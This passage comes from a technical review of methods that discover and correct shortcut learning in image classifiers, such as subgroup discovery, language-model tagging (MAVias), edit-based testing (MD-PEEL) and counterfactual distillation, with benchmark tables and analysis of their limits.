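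Zhang and colleagues assumed that the number of true subgroups was known. When they increased the number of directions from 2 to 10 on CIFAR-100, DIM's similarity rose from 9.9 to 29.9 and Domino's from 6.1 to 13.5. They interpret this as stability, but the score would tend to rise even if the later directions were meaningless, so it can't show how many subgroups exist. Up to five directions, each new one adds a cosine to the sum. Beyond five, extra directions give the five true subgroups more candidates to match.

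Underestimating the number of directions, using three instead of five, slightly lowered mean accuracy on the two worst subgroups after adding data, from 40.35% to 39.22%. This was still higher than the 37.80% from Jain and colleagues' method.

### How much the repairs helped

The next table gives accuracy on the worst and second-worst subgroup of each class, averaged over classes, and on all test images.

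| Method | CIFAR-100: worst | Second worst | All | Breeds: worst | Second worst | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 24.8 | 33.6 | 44.4 | 52.4 | 58.4 | 72.7 |
| JTT | 26.9 | 34.6 | 48.5 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Group DRO, labels from Jain and colleagues | 26.7 | 34.5 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 69.6 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO, labels from Domino | 25.9 | 34.8 | 47.2 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| Group DRO, hard labels from DIM | 27.2 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 80.7 |
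| Group DRO, soft labels from DIM | 27.2 | 38.4 | 49.8 | 69.4 | 75.3 | 82.5 |
| Added data, chosen by Jain and colleagues' method | 33.7 | 41.9 | 53.1 | 71.6 | 79.5 | 89.7 |
| Added data, chosen by DIM | 35.6 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 89.7 |

Soft labels helped more than hard ones, except on the worst CIFAR-100 subgroup. But much of the improvement over ERM doesn't depend on finding several subgroups. JTT, which doesn't look for subgroups, gained 12.3 points over ERM on the worst Breeds subgroup, compared with 17.0 for soft Group DRO. On CIFAR-100, JTT came within 0.3 points of soft Group DRO.

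Adding images chosen by DIM improved results on the worst subgroup by 10.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 20.1 on Breeds. Images chosen with Jain and colleagues' single direction achieved most of that gain, at 8.9 and 19.2 points. The comparison does not include the same number of images chosen at random, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from having more data.

These repairs also raised accuracy on all images, whereas removing a shortcut usually lowers accuracy on the training mix. The difference probably comes from the type of subgroup. Every beaver is an aquatic mammal, so "beaver" is not a cue that points to the wrong class, and CIFAR-100 has as many training images of beavers as of dolphins. The network may do badly on beavers because they look like other furry animals. Each photograph also shows only one of the five kinds of animal, while a photograph of a truck can contain both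 a misleading background and a misleading object. The experiments therefore show that DIM can help with several difficult subgroups, but not whether it removes several shortcuts or avoids the Whac-a-Mole effect.

### What the descriptions can establish

Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong misleading cues, is closer to the shortcut problem but has no true subgroups to check against. Zhang and colleagues found five subgroups per class and ranked them by how well the classifier did with the object masked. If it still recognizes a "balance beam" when the beam is hidden, it must be using something else. The descriptions of the two most biased subgroups mentioned small children playing and the women's uneven bars for "balance beam", and people skiing on snow and large numbers of dogs for "dog sled".

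The masking test is evidence that the classifier uses the surroundings, but the descriptions do not establish which part of them it uses. They summarize captions of LAION images that resemble the direction, and these images can share several things, such as children and an indoor gym. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that finding a subgroup may not show whether its errors come from one cue, several cues or a lack of evidence for the object itself. To test the description, an engineer would need to compare the classifier's predictions on photographs of balance beams with and without children.

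In a user study, *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that participants formed different hypotheses from the same subgroup of images. Even when a description fitted most of the subgroup, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that matched the description.

Automatic descriptions can be wrong. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) used two earlier methods to explain a group of misclassified women in CelebA. One gave "native" as the explanation, and the other, Domino, gave "man". Their method, CB-SLICE, uses a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "lake" or "medium size", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. It clusters the misclassified images by their concept scores and reports the concepts that most affect membership of each cluster.

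On Waterbirds, this revealed two cues acting together, bird size and background. The network classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its errors. One cluster contained landbirds on lakes that the network wrongly judged to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, and nearly all of those on lakes are. Describing errors in this detail requires annotation, because the model trained on 112 labelled bird parts and the background. The method could not name a shortcut outside that list of concepts.

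### Later tests with several subgroups

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test with two planted shortcuts. They added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to chest X-rays so that both cues predicted disease in training. A simplified version of Domino, without access to the cue labels, produced separate clusters for all four combinations: neither cue, lines only, tag only and both. The cues were deliberately strong, so weaker ones may be harder to separate.

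They then applied the method to a network that detects enlarged hearts in ordinary X-rays. It found 15 subgroups with accuracies from 61% to 92%, compared with 80% to 94% for groups defined by recorded information such as age and sex. Most of the difference in range comes from one subgroup, without which the lowest accuracy is 76%. The network answered "enlarged" for almost every image in that subgroup, and its accuracy was 61% because about 61% of those patients had an enlarged heart. Since the clustering uses the network's predictions, it can form such a group even when the images share no visual cue.

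Another weak subgroup contained many patients with pacemakers. Training with Group DRO, using membership in this subgroup as the group label, raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so a gain of this size could be due to chance. Bissoto and colleagues did not report whether this training made the network worse on the other 14 subgroups.

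Other studies use Precision@10. For each true subgroup, this measure takes the best-matching discovered subgroup and counts how many of its ten most typical images belong to the true one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced *GH-ESD*, which has a language model propose causes of failure and keeps those where errors become more common the better an image fits the description. They compared it with several other methods, including FACTS, which makes a network rely more on shortcuts and then clusters its errors. On NICO++, each class was associated with a context in 75%, 90% or 95% of images.

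| Dataset | Jain and colleagues | Domino | FACTS | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| NICO++, 75% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| NICO++, 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| NICO++, 95% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Domino scored perfectly on Waterbirds, but roughly three quarters of the images it returned on NICO++ were wrong. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, that the number of subgroups on which a model fails affects how well discovery methods work.

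Domino's Waterbirds score also depends on the setup. Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 for an ordinary network, and only about 5% of all the images in the matched subgroups were correct. One likely reason is that they drew their validation images from the training mix, whereas the official validation set breaks the link between bird and background. A validation set without such a link is the same hidden advantage that helped ShortcutProbe on UrbanCars. On concept bottleneck models, CB-SLICE scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on four datasets with two true subgroups each, while Domino scored between 0.41 and 0.86.

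Methods that discover biased subgroups equally well can differ in how much they help correct the classifier. FACTS and Domino both scored 0.90 for subgroup discovery on CelebA, but when Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer using the discovered subgroups, worst-group accuracy was 60.0% with FACTS, 82.7% with Domino and 88.2% with GH-ESD.

Some recent methods do not set the number of shortcuts in advance. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) splits a network's features into ten concepts per class, then flags any concept that a corrective step usually adds to missed images and removes from false alarms. On Waterbirds, it flagged 4.3 concepts on average, and suppressing the highest-ranked ones raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points without retraining. On CelebA, the gain was at most 10.4 points, and the flagged concepts matched gender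 only weakly. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) trains one last layer for each suspected attribute but uses only the layer whose attribute best matches a new image, so an image with two misleading cues gets one correction. Both studies tested on datasets that each have one named shortcut.

Even a correct description of both shortcuts may not be enough to fix them both. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) gave a repair method expert-written prompts that named the background and the second object in UrbanCars, but correcting one shortcut still made the other worse. The paper's likely explanation is that the two cues have overlapping directions in the frozen embedding space, so removing one direction leaves part of the other behind. DIM's directions are always perpendicular, because each step searches only the part of the space that earlier steps left.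 If the true cues overlap, DIM has to assign the shared part to whichever direction it finds first, so at least one of its directions will not correspond to exactly one cue.

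## Finding shortcuts with language models and testing them with image edits

A description such as "people skiing on snow" is only a guess about why a classifier fails. Language models can produce many such guesses. *MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model before training to identify the parts of each image that are irrelevant to its class, and treats them all as possible shortcuts. Alavi's MD-PEEL procedure starts from a trained classifier's mistakes and edits images to test each guess.

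### MAVias: a list of irrelevant tags for every image

MAVias works in four steps:

1. A tagging model describes each training image with words from a vocabulary of 4,585 tags. For one UrbanCars image these included "car", "forest", "hydrant", "red" and "sedan".
2. A language model (GPT-4o) reads the class name and the tags and returns the tags that describe the object itself, such as its parts, defining features and typical behaviour. All other tags count as irrelevant. For the class "bee", the instructions give "wing" as a relevant tag and "flower" as an irrelevant one.
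3. A CLIP model turns the phrase "a photo of", followed by the image's irrelevant tags, into one embedding $e$.
4. A linear projection $g$ maps this embedding to the size of the main network's features $h$. The last layer $f$ scores both, and training uses the sum:

$$z = z_{\text{main}} + z_{\text{tag}} = f(h) + f(g(e)).$$

After training, only the main network and its last layer remain. As in BAdd, the addition makes the main network learn mostly from conflicting images, but one embedding can include any number of cues.

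The loss has a second term, which controls the relative size of the two sets of scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(z, y) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\big(\lVert z_{\text{main}}\rVert - \lambda \lVert z_{\text{tag}}\rVert\big)^2.$$

For UrbanCars, $\lambda = 0.4$, so this pushes the main scores towards 40% of the size of the tag scores. Removing the term lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 93.7% to 89.4%. The best $\lambda$ was smaller when the shortcuts were stronger, which makes it harder to choose for an engineer who doesn't know how strong they are.

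On UrbanCars, MAVias reached 92.8% accuracy on the training mix. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points when the background conflicted with the class, by 2.4 when the object did, and by 6.7 when both did. The resulting 86.1% on fully conflicting images is close to the 87.1% of BAdd, which uses labels for both shortcuts. The tags captured both cues. On urban cars in the training set, the tag scores alone gave the right class for 98.4% of fully aligned images, 67.4% of those where only the object conflicted, 54.2% of those where only the background did, and none of the ten where both did.

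Sarridis and colleagues also trained on ImageNet-9 without naming any shortcut. The table includes spectral decoupling, which penalizes large output scores without identifying shortcuts.

| Test images | ERM | Spectral decoupling | MAVias |
|---|---|---|---|
| original photographs | 97.7 | 98.2 | 96.9 |
| object on a background from a random class | 85.1 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
| object alone on black | 93.1 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
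| object blacked out | 64.2 | 62.6 | 53.0 |
| background only, black box over the object | 35.2 | 31.4 | 21.8 |

(Accuracy in percent. In the last two rows, lower is better.)

MAVias relies much less on the background when the object is missing. When the object is present on a new background, which matters more in use, it beats spectral decoupling by 0.7 points, about as much as results vary between training runs. These tests also cover only backgrounds, so they don't measure what happened to the other tagged cues.

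Another comparison tried to cover all the shortcuts by splitting each class into images with at least one tag associated with higher accuracy and images with none. MAVias's worst-group accuracy was 15.4 points higher than the next-best method's on UrbanCars and 35.2 points higher on CelebA. However, the groups were based on the same tags that MAVias had trained against, which favours it over methods that didn't use them.

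### When the language model misjudges a tag

If the language model labels a shortcut as relevant, the tag never enters the embedding, and the main network can learn that shortcut as in ordinary training. If it labels part of the object as irrelevant, true evidence goes into the tag scores. In an extreme case, if every truck were tagged "truck", the tag scores alone could classify the training images. The main network would then get little training signal for learning about trucks, and the tag scores are removed at test time.

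Sarridis and colleagues checked GPT-4o against their own judgments. On UrbanCars, 89.2% of the tags it called relevant were relevant, but it found only 71.7% of the relevant tags and put the rest on the irrelevant list. On CelebA the figures were 81.8% and 75.0%. The ImageNet-9 lists also contain errors. For example, "swim" is listed as irrelevant for fish and "fur" for carnivores. Such errors could contribute to the lower accuracy on objects shown alone, although Sarridis and colleagues attribute it to ERM's use of cues on the object, such as its colour.

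One wrong decision often does little harm because several tags describe the same cue. On Waterbirds, "water", "sea", "lake" and "pond" all indicate the background. Replacing GPT-4o with four smaller open models gave worst-group accuracies between 91.9% and 93.6%. Using only 30% of the vocabulary still gave 91.1%, but using 20% gave only 79.4%. When a cue has one tag or none, no other tags can make up for a mistake. For example, a general vocabulary might not include a hospital's metal token on an X-ray.

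MAVias also never checks whether a classifier uses a tagged cue. That takes an experiment on the classifier itself.

### PEEL: testing a suspected shortcut by editing it

Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), starts with an ERM classifier and repeats five steps:

1. **Propose.** In the basic version, an engineer lists candidate edits. MD-PEEL, the mistake-driven version, compares two sets of images from each class: up to 200 held-out images that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong, and the 500 training images it gets right most confidently. A vision-language model captions them, CLIP scores them for a few hundred words, and a language model merges the differences into at most eight hypotheses. For urban cars, one was that "rural landscapes" are more common in the difficult images. A filter drops hypotheses about the object itself.
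2. **Edit.** MD-PEEL removes the suspected cue from confident images or adds it to difficult ones. A *validator*, usually another model, rejects edits that appear to have changed the object.
3. **Evaluate.** The procedure measures how far each edit moves the *logit margin*, the score of one class minus the score of the other. An edit passes if it moves the margin significantly more than placebo edits do.
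4. **Audit.** A more reliable judge inspects 50 accepted edits of each type. PEEL drops the type if the true share of bad edits could plausibly exceed 15%. With no bad edits among 50, the 95% upper limit is 5.8%, because $0.942^{50} \approx 0.05$. Four bad edits are enough for rejection.
5. **Learn.** The classifier trains again from its initial weights, with the surviving edits applied to every image. The loop stops when no new edit passes.

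On UrbanCars, swapping the background moved the margin by about 5.0 on average, and swapping the second object moved it by about 4.5. Flips, crops and colour changes moved it by at most 1.8. After retraining, the share of predictions changed by a background swap fell from 22.9% to 1.0%, and the share changed by an object swap fell from 18.0% to 0.3%.

The audit matters because the margin test does not distinguish a shortcut from the object itself. Replacing the car with one of the other type also changes the margin a lot, and only the audit removed that edit. On the watermarked Waterbirds images, skipping the audit lowered worst-group accuracy from 98.2% to 85.6%. However, these audits used the true content of each image, and a human or a second model would make some mistakes.

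The test's results also depend on the choice of placebo. MD-PEEL first used slight blurring and brightness changes, which were too weak because the confident images have unusually high margins, so almost any large edit lowers them. Alavi checked this by replacing backgrounds with others of the same type, which should not count as removing a shortcut, and the test still confirmed 10 of 30 such edits. With same-type replacements as the placebo, the test confirmed none of 64 further sham edits and all 34 real edits from the first round. Alavi chose this stricter placebo after seeing the main results, but it didn't change which edits the final classifiers trained on.

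### Why counting changed predictions can miss redundant shortcuts

A simpler test would count how many predictions an edit changes, but it can miss shortcuts if each is edited alone. Suppose the object contributes 1.0 point to the correct class, each of two shortcuts contributes 0.8, and both shortcuts agree with the label in every available image. The margin is then 2.6. Reversing either shortcut alone subtracts twice its contribution and leaves 1.0, so no prediction changes and the engineer wrongly concludes that the classifier uses neither cue. Reversing both lowers the margin to −0.6 and makes the prediction wrong.

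The margin test finds both shortcuts because each edit moves the score by 1.6 points. Alavi compared the tests on the cat and dog photographs with eight artificial shortcuts. Randomizing any single shortcut changed at most 1.3% of the original network's predictions. Counting changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the margin test found all eight in every run and led to a worst-group accuracy of 71.2%.

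The margin test can also select more edits than necessary, because it keeps adding them while the classifier uses any shortcut, even a weak one that the object would always outweigh. In Alavi's logistic model, counting changed predictions selects the smallest sufficient set if the data contain enough conflicting images. An engineer whose edits are expensive or risky might want that smaller set, but needs images with several misleading cues to find it safely.

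### How many bad edits training can tolerate

A *false accept* is an edit that changes the object but keeps the old label, such as an image in which a sedan has replaced the truck and the label still says "country". If a share $\delta$ of training images are false accepts, the object's shape no longer indicates the labelled class with probability $p$ but with

$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta = p - \delta(2p-1).$$

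The classifier gets every group right, as in the additive rule, only if the log-odds of $p_\delta$ exceed the combined salience of the uncovered shortcuts, $R_U$. Writing $\sigma(R) = 1/(1+e^{-R})$ for the probability that corresponds to log-odds $R$, the condition is $p_\delta > \sigma(R_U)$. Solving for $\delta$ gives the largest tolerable share:

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R_U)}{2p-1}.$$

Suppose car shape predicts the label correctly 98% of the time. If one shortcut that is 95% accurate stays uncovered, $\sigma(R_U)$ is 0.95 and the tolerance is $0.03/0.96$, about 3%. If every shortcut is covered, $\sigma(R_U)$ is 0.5 and the tolerance is $0.48/0.96$, or 50%. If two such shortcuts stay uncovered, the classifier fails even with perfect edits. Partial coverage therefore requires much more accurate edits than full coverage.

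The limit can be even stricter if an uncovered shortcut matches the label in every training image. Suppose all country cars are on country roads, and an edit puts a sedan on a forest road with the label "country". That picture looks exactly like a real sedan on a forest road, whose correct label is "urban", so a network that fits the edited picture must misclassify the real one. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, one false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A strong enough penalty on large weights prevented this. A genuine image in which the uncovered shortcut doesn't match the label can also prevent it.

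Alavi then injected errors into the watermarked Waterbirds images by swapping in a bird of the other class. With only the background covered, a 5% error rate lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. With full coverage, accuracy was still 85.9% at a 10% error rate, and it was 96.9% without PEEL's *consistency term*, an extra loss that rewards the network for giving the same prediction before and after an edit. When an edit changes the bird, this term teaches the network to ignore the bird.

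The formula had predicted more tolerance than this. The watermark agrees with the label 90% of the time, so with a nearly perfect core the predicted limits were 10% with the background covered and 50% with both cues covered. But one class supplied only 21% of the images. If $\pi$ is the share of one class, the smaller class starts at a disadvantage of $|\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}|$, which has to be added to $R_U$:

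$$\delta^*_\pi = \frac{p - \sigma\!\left(R_U + \left|\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right|\right)}{2p-1}.$$

The correction lowers the limits to 3% and 21%, close to where accuracy broke down. Alavi derived it after seeing the first prediction fail, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. On cats and dogs, whose classes were balanced, accuracy fell gradually instead of collapsing at a threshold.

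Automatic editors can easily exceed these limits. In a pilot on UrbanCars, the image editor InstructPix2Pix redrew the object in 81% of its edits, and in the same share of the edits that the validator accepted. Alavi also trained a network to generate its own edits, with CLIP as the validator. The network learned to paint over the animal, and CLIP accepted 79% of such edits on cats and dogs and 92% on Waterbirds. Pasting the original object back into the edited picture, or repainting only the area outside it, almost eliminated these errors.

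### A guarantee for single edits only

The audit also supports a bound on the classifier's error. An edited image can be misclassified only if the original was misclassified or the edit changed the prediction. Let $\Gamma_t$ be the share of accepted edits of type $t$ that change the prediction, and $\bar\delta_t$ the audit's upper limit on bad edits. Apart from allowances for sampling error,

$$\text{error after editing} \;\le\; \text{ordinary error} + \max_t \frac{\Gamma_t}{1-\bar\delta_t}.$$

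On watermarked Waterbirds, the bound was between 7.8% and 8.9%, while the measured error was below 2%. The bound assumes that the validator's decisions don't depend on the image's content or on whether the edit changes the classifier's prediction. In simulations where the validator rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed predictions, the bound failed in 98% of trials.

With several shortcuts, the bound's greater weakness is that it covers only one edit at a time. In one simulation with two uncovered shortcuts, reversing each one separately gave error rates of 32.5% and 28.0%. When both shortcuts pointed to the wrong class and the core feature was intact, the classifier got every image wrong. A low bound on single edits therefore does not rule out the large joint gap seen on UrbanCars.

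### Results with ready-made and generated edits

Alavi tested MD-PEEL in two ways. In the first, a language model matched each hypothesis to an edit in a ready-made library, which included the benchmarks' own operations: swapping the background, toggling the watermark or swapping the second object. In the second, an image generator made the edits. The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Best with group labels" is the best result among several methods, including Group DRO and DFR.

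| Method | Watermarked Waterbirds | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA hair colour | Spawrious | Spawrious, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| ShortcutProbe | – | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 32.7 |
| Best with group labels | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 80.1 | 44.1 |
| MD-PEEL, library | 98.0 | 93.5 | 94.1 | – | – | – |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 46.5 |

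With the library, MD-PEEL beat every method that used group labels. With generated edits, it beat ERM on every dataset except CelebA, but on UrbanCars it scored 22 points lower than with the library, and the three runs ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%.

The generated edits changed the object in at most 0.3% of edited training images. Their main fault was that they often had no effect. According to detectors trained on the true backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the background type. These figures somewhat understate the editor's success, because some hypotheses, such as adding a sailboat, did not require a different background. But the validator was also too lenient, and often marked edits as successful when the detectors indicated that they had failed. None of the three editors used to add or remove watermarks succeeded more than 9% of the time.

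Ineffective edits have the same effect as editing only some of the training images. If 30% of the edits work, the salience of a 95% shortcut falls only from 2.94 to 1.48. In one UrbanCars run, generated edits left a background gap of −12.1 but an object gap of only −2.8. The editor had repainted everything around the car, which usually removed or replaced the second object too.

On CelebA, the editor had to change a person's gender without changing hair colour, and the validator accepted only 19% of the edits. In one run, the audit rejected the hypothesis about men because 11 of 33 edits appeared to change the hair or the person. It kept the hypotheses about beards and a sports stadium, and training on those edits lowered worst-group accuracy to 35.0%. In the other two runs no hypothesis survived, so the procedure returned the original classifier, which was a better outcome but left the gender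 shortcut in place.

Generating edits is also slow. Editing one training set took between 2 and 14 hours on a graphics processor, while running all of PEEL with ready-made edits took less than 20 minutes.

### What the library result says about discovery

The 94.1% on UrbanCars is good evidence that a classifier's mistakes can help identify the right kinds of cue. MD-PEEL identified both the background and the second object in every run. Another version used no class labels and looked for uncertain predictions and disagreements between two classifiers. It selected the same operations in all nine runs on the three datasets with a library.

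MD-PEEL's 94.1% on UrbanCars is weak evidence that it can discover a shortcut for which nobody has prepared an edit. The language model chose from a short menu that already contained exact edits for both UrbanCars shortcuts, and PEEL with a hand-written list reached the same score. Hypotheses that matched no edit on the menu were not tested, and the margin test rejected none of the 89 it could test in the first round. The choice of edits does matter when some are harmful. On watermarked Waterbirds, random edits from a library that also included irrelevant edits and bird swaps reached only 76.3%.

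The balanced UrbanCars validation set made discovery easier, as it did for ShortcutProbe. About three quarters of MD-PEEL's difficult images had a misleading background. The watermarked Waterbirds test was harder in this respect, since only 10% to 13% of the difficult images had a misleading background. MD-PEEL still found both cues there, although in one run it found the watermark only after covering the background.

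Spawrious has no library, so generating edits for it tests more of the process. The generated edits raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on one version of the dataset and 12 on the other. Choosing among edits may still be unnecessary when all of them are safe. In Alavi's experiment with text classifiers, training on all 12 kinds of rewrite did at least as well as training on a selection of them.

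### Counterfactuals aimed at the classifier's decision

MD-PEEL describes a cue in words before editing it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that omits this description, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD). A diffusion model alters an image until the classifier's prediction changes, producing a *counterfactual*. A teacher, who can be a person or another model, then decides whether the object's class has really changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label, retrains the classifier, and repeats the cycle.

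An engineer therefore doesn't have to name the shortcut. If a classifier relies on alleys, the easiest way to change its prediction from "country car" to "urban car" may be to draw an alley behind the truck. The truck itself hasn't changed, so the teacher keeps the label "country". When the label was hair colour, the first counterfactuals added or removed makeup, and they changed the hair only after retraining.

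Bender and colleagues tested CFKD with 1,000 images per dataset on the first three tasks below. The follicle images come from rat ovaries, and follicle size is a shortcut for developmental stage. The table gives average accuracy over four groups.

| Task | Original | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| smiling, with a copyright tag as the shortcut | 51.3 | 53.0 | 79.6 |
| blond hair, with gender as the shortcut | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
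| cancer cells, with the hospital as the shortcut | 55.3 | 71.9 | 78.7 |
| follicle stage, with size as the shortcut | 65.9 | 73.3 | 83.9 |

CFKD also worked when the training data had no conflicting images, a case in which DFR has nothing to rebalance. But most experiments used a teacher network trained on data without the artificial shortcut, which an engineer normally doesn't have. A human teacher also helped in a test on simple squares. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance performance, so the teacher's judgments matter, not just the extra images.

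Bender and colleagues say that CFKD scales to multiple shortcuts without a problem, but their results do not establish this, because each dataset has one measured shortcut and the score averages over its groups. A method could leave a second cue untouched, or even strengthen reliance on it, without changing the score. CFKD also depends heavily on its generator. On the cancer images, it scored between 48.4% and 55.3% with three other generators, no better than the original classifier.

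*Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) generates the missing combinations directly. The method learns a text token that represents the object, then uses a diffusion model to combine the object with elements from images of other classes. Unlike CFKD, this method does not need to find a change that alters the classifier's answer, so it could vary several surroundings at once.

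Image generators learn associations from their own training data, which is a problem when their edits are used to test for shortcuts. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that a text instruction does not tell an editing model which features cause which, so even a small edit can bring unwanted changes. A model asked to add a fire hydrant might also make the road look more urban. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) identifies the speed and quality of generation as the bottleneck for training on counterfactuals. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), faster methods often make changes too weak to see, or change hair colour and gender together. For a hair-colour classifier, changing both alters the true signal (hair colour) along with the shortcut (gender), so the edited image does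 not isolate the shortcut, whether it keeps the old label or gets a new one.
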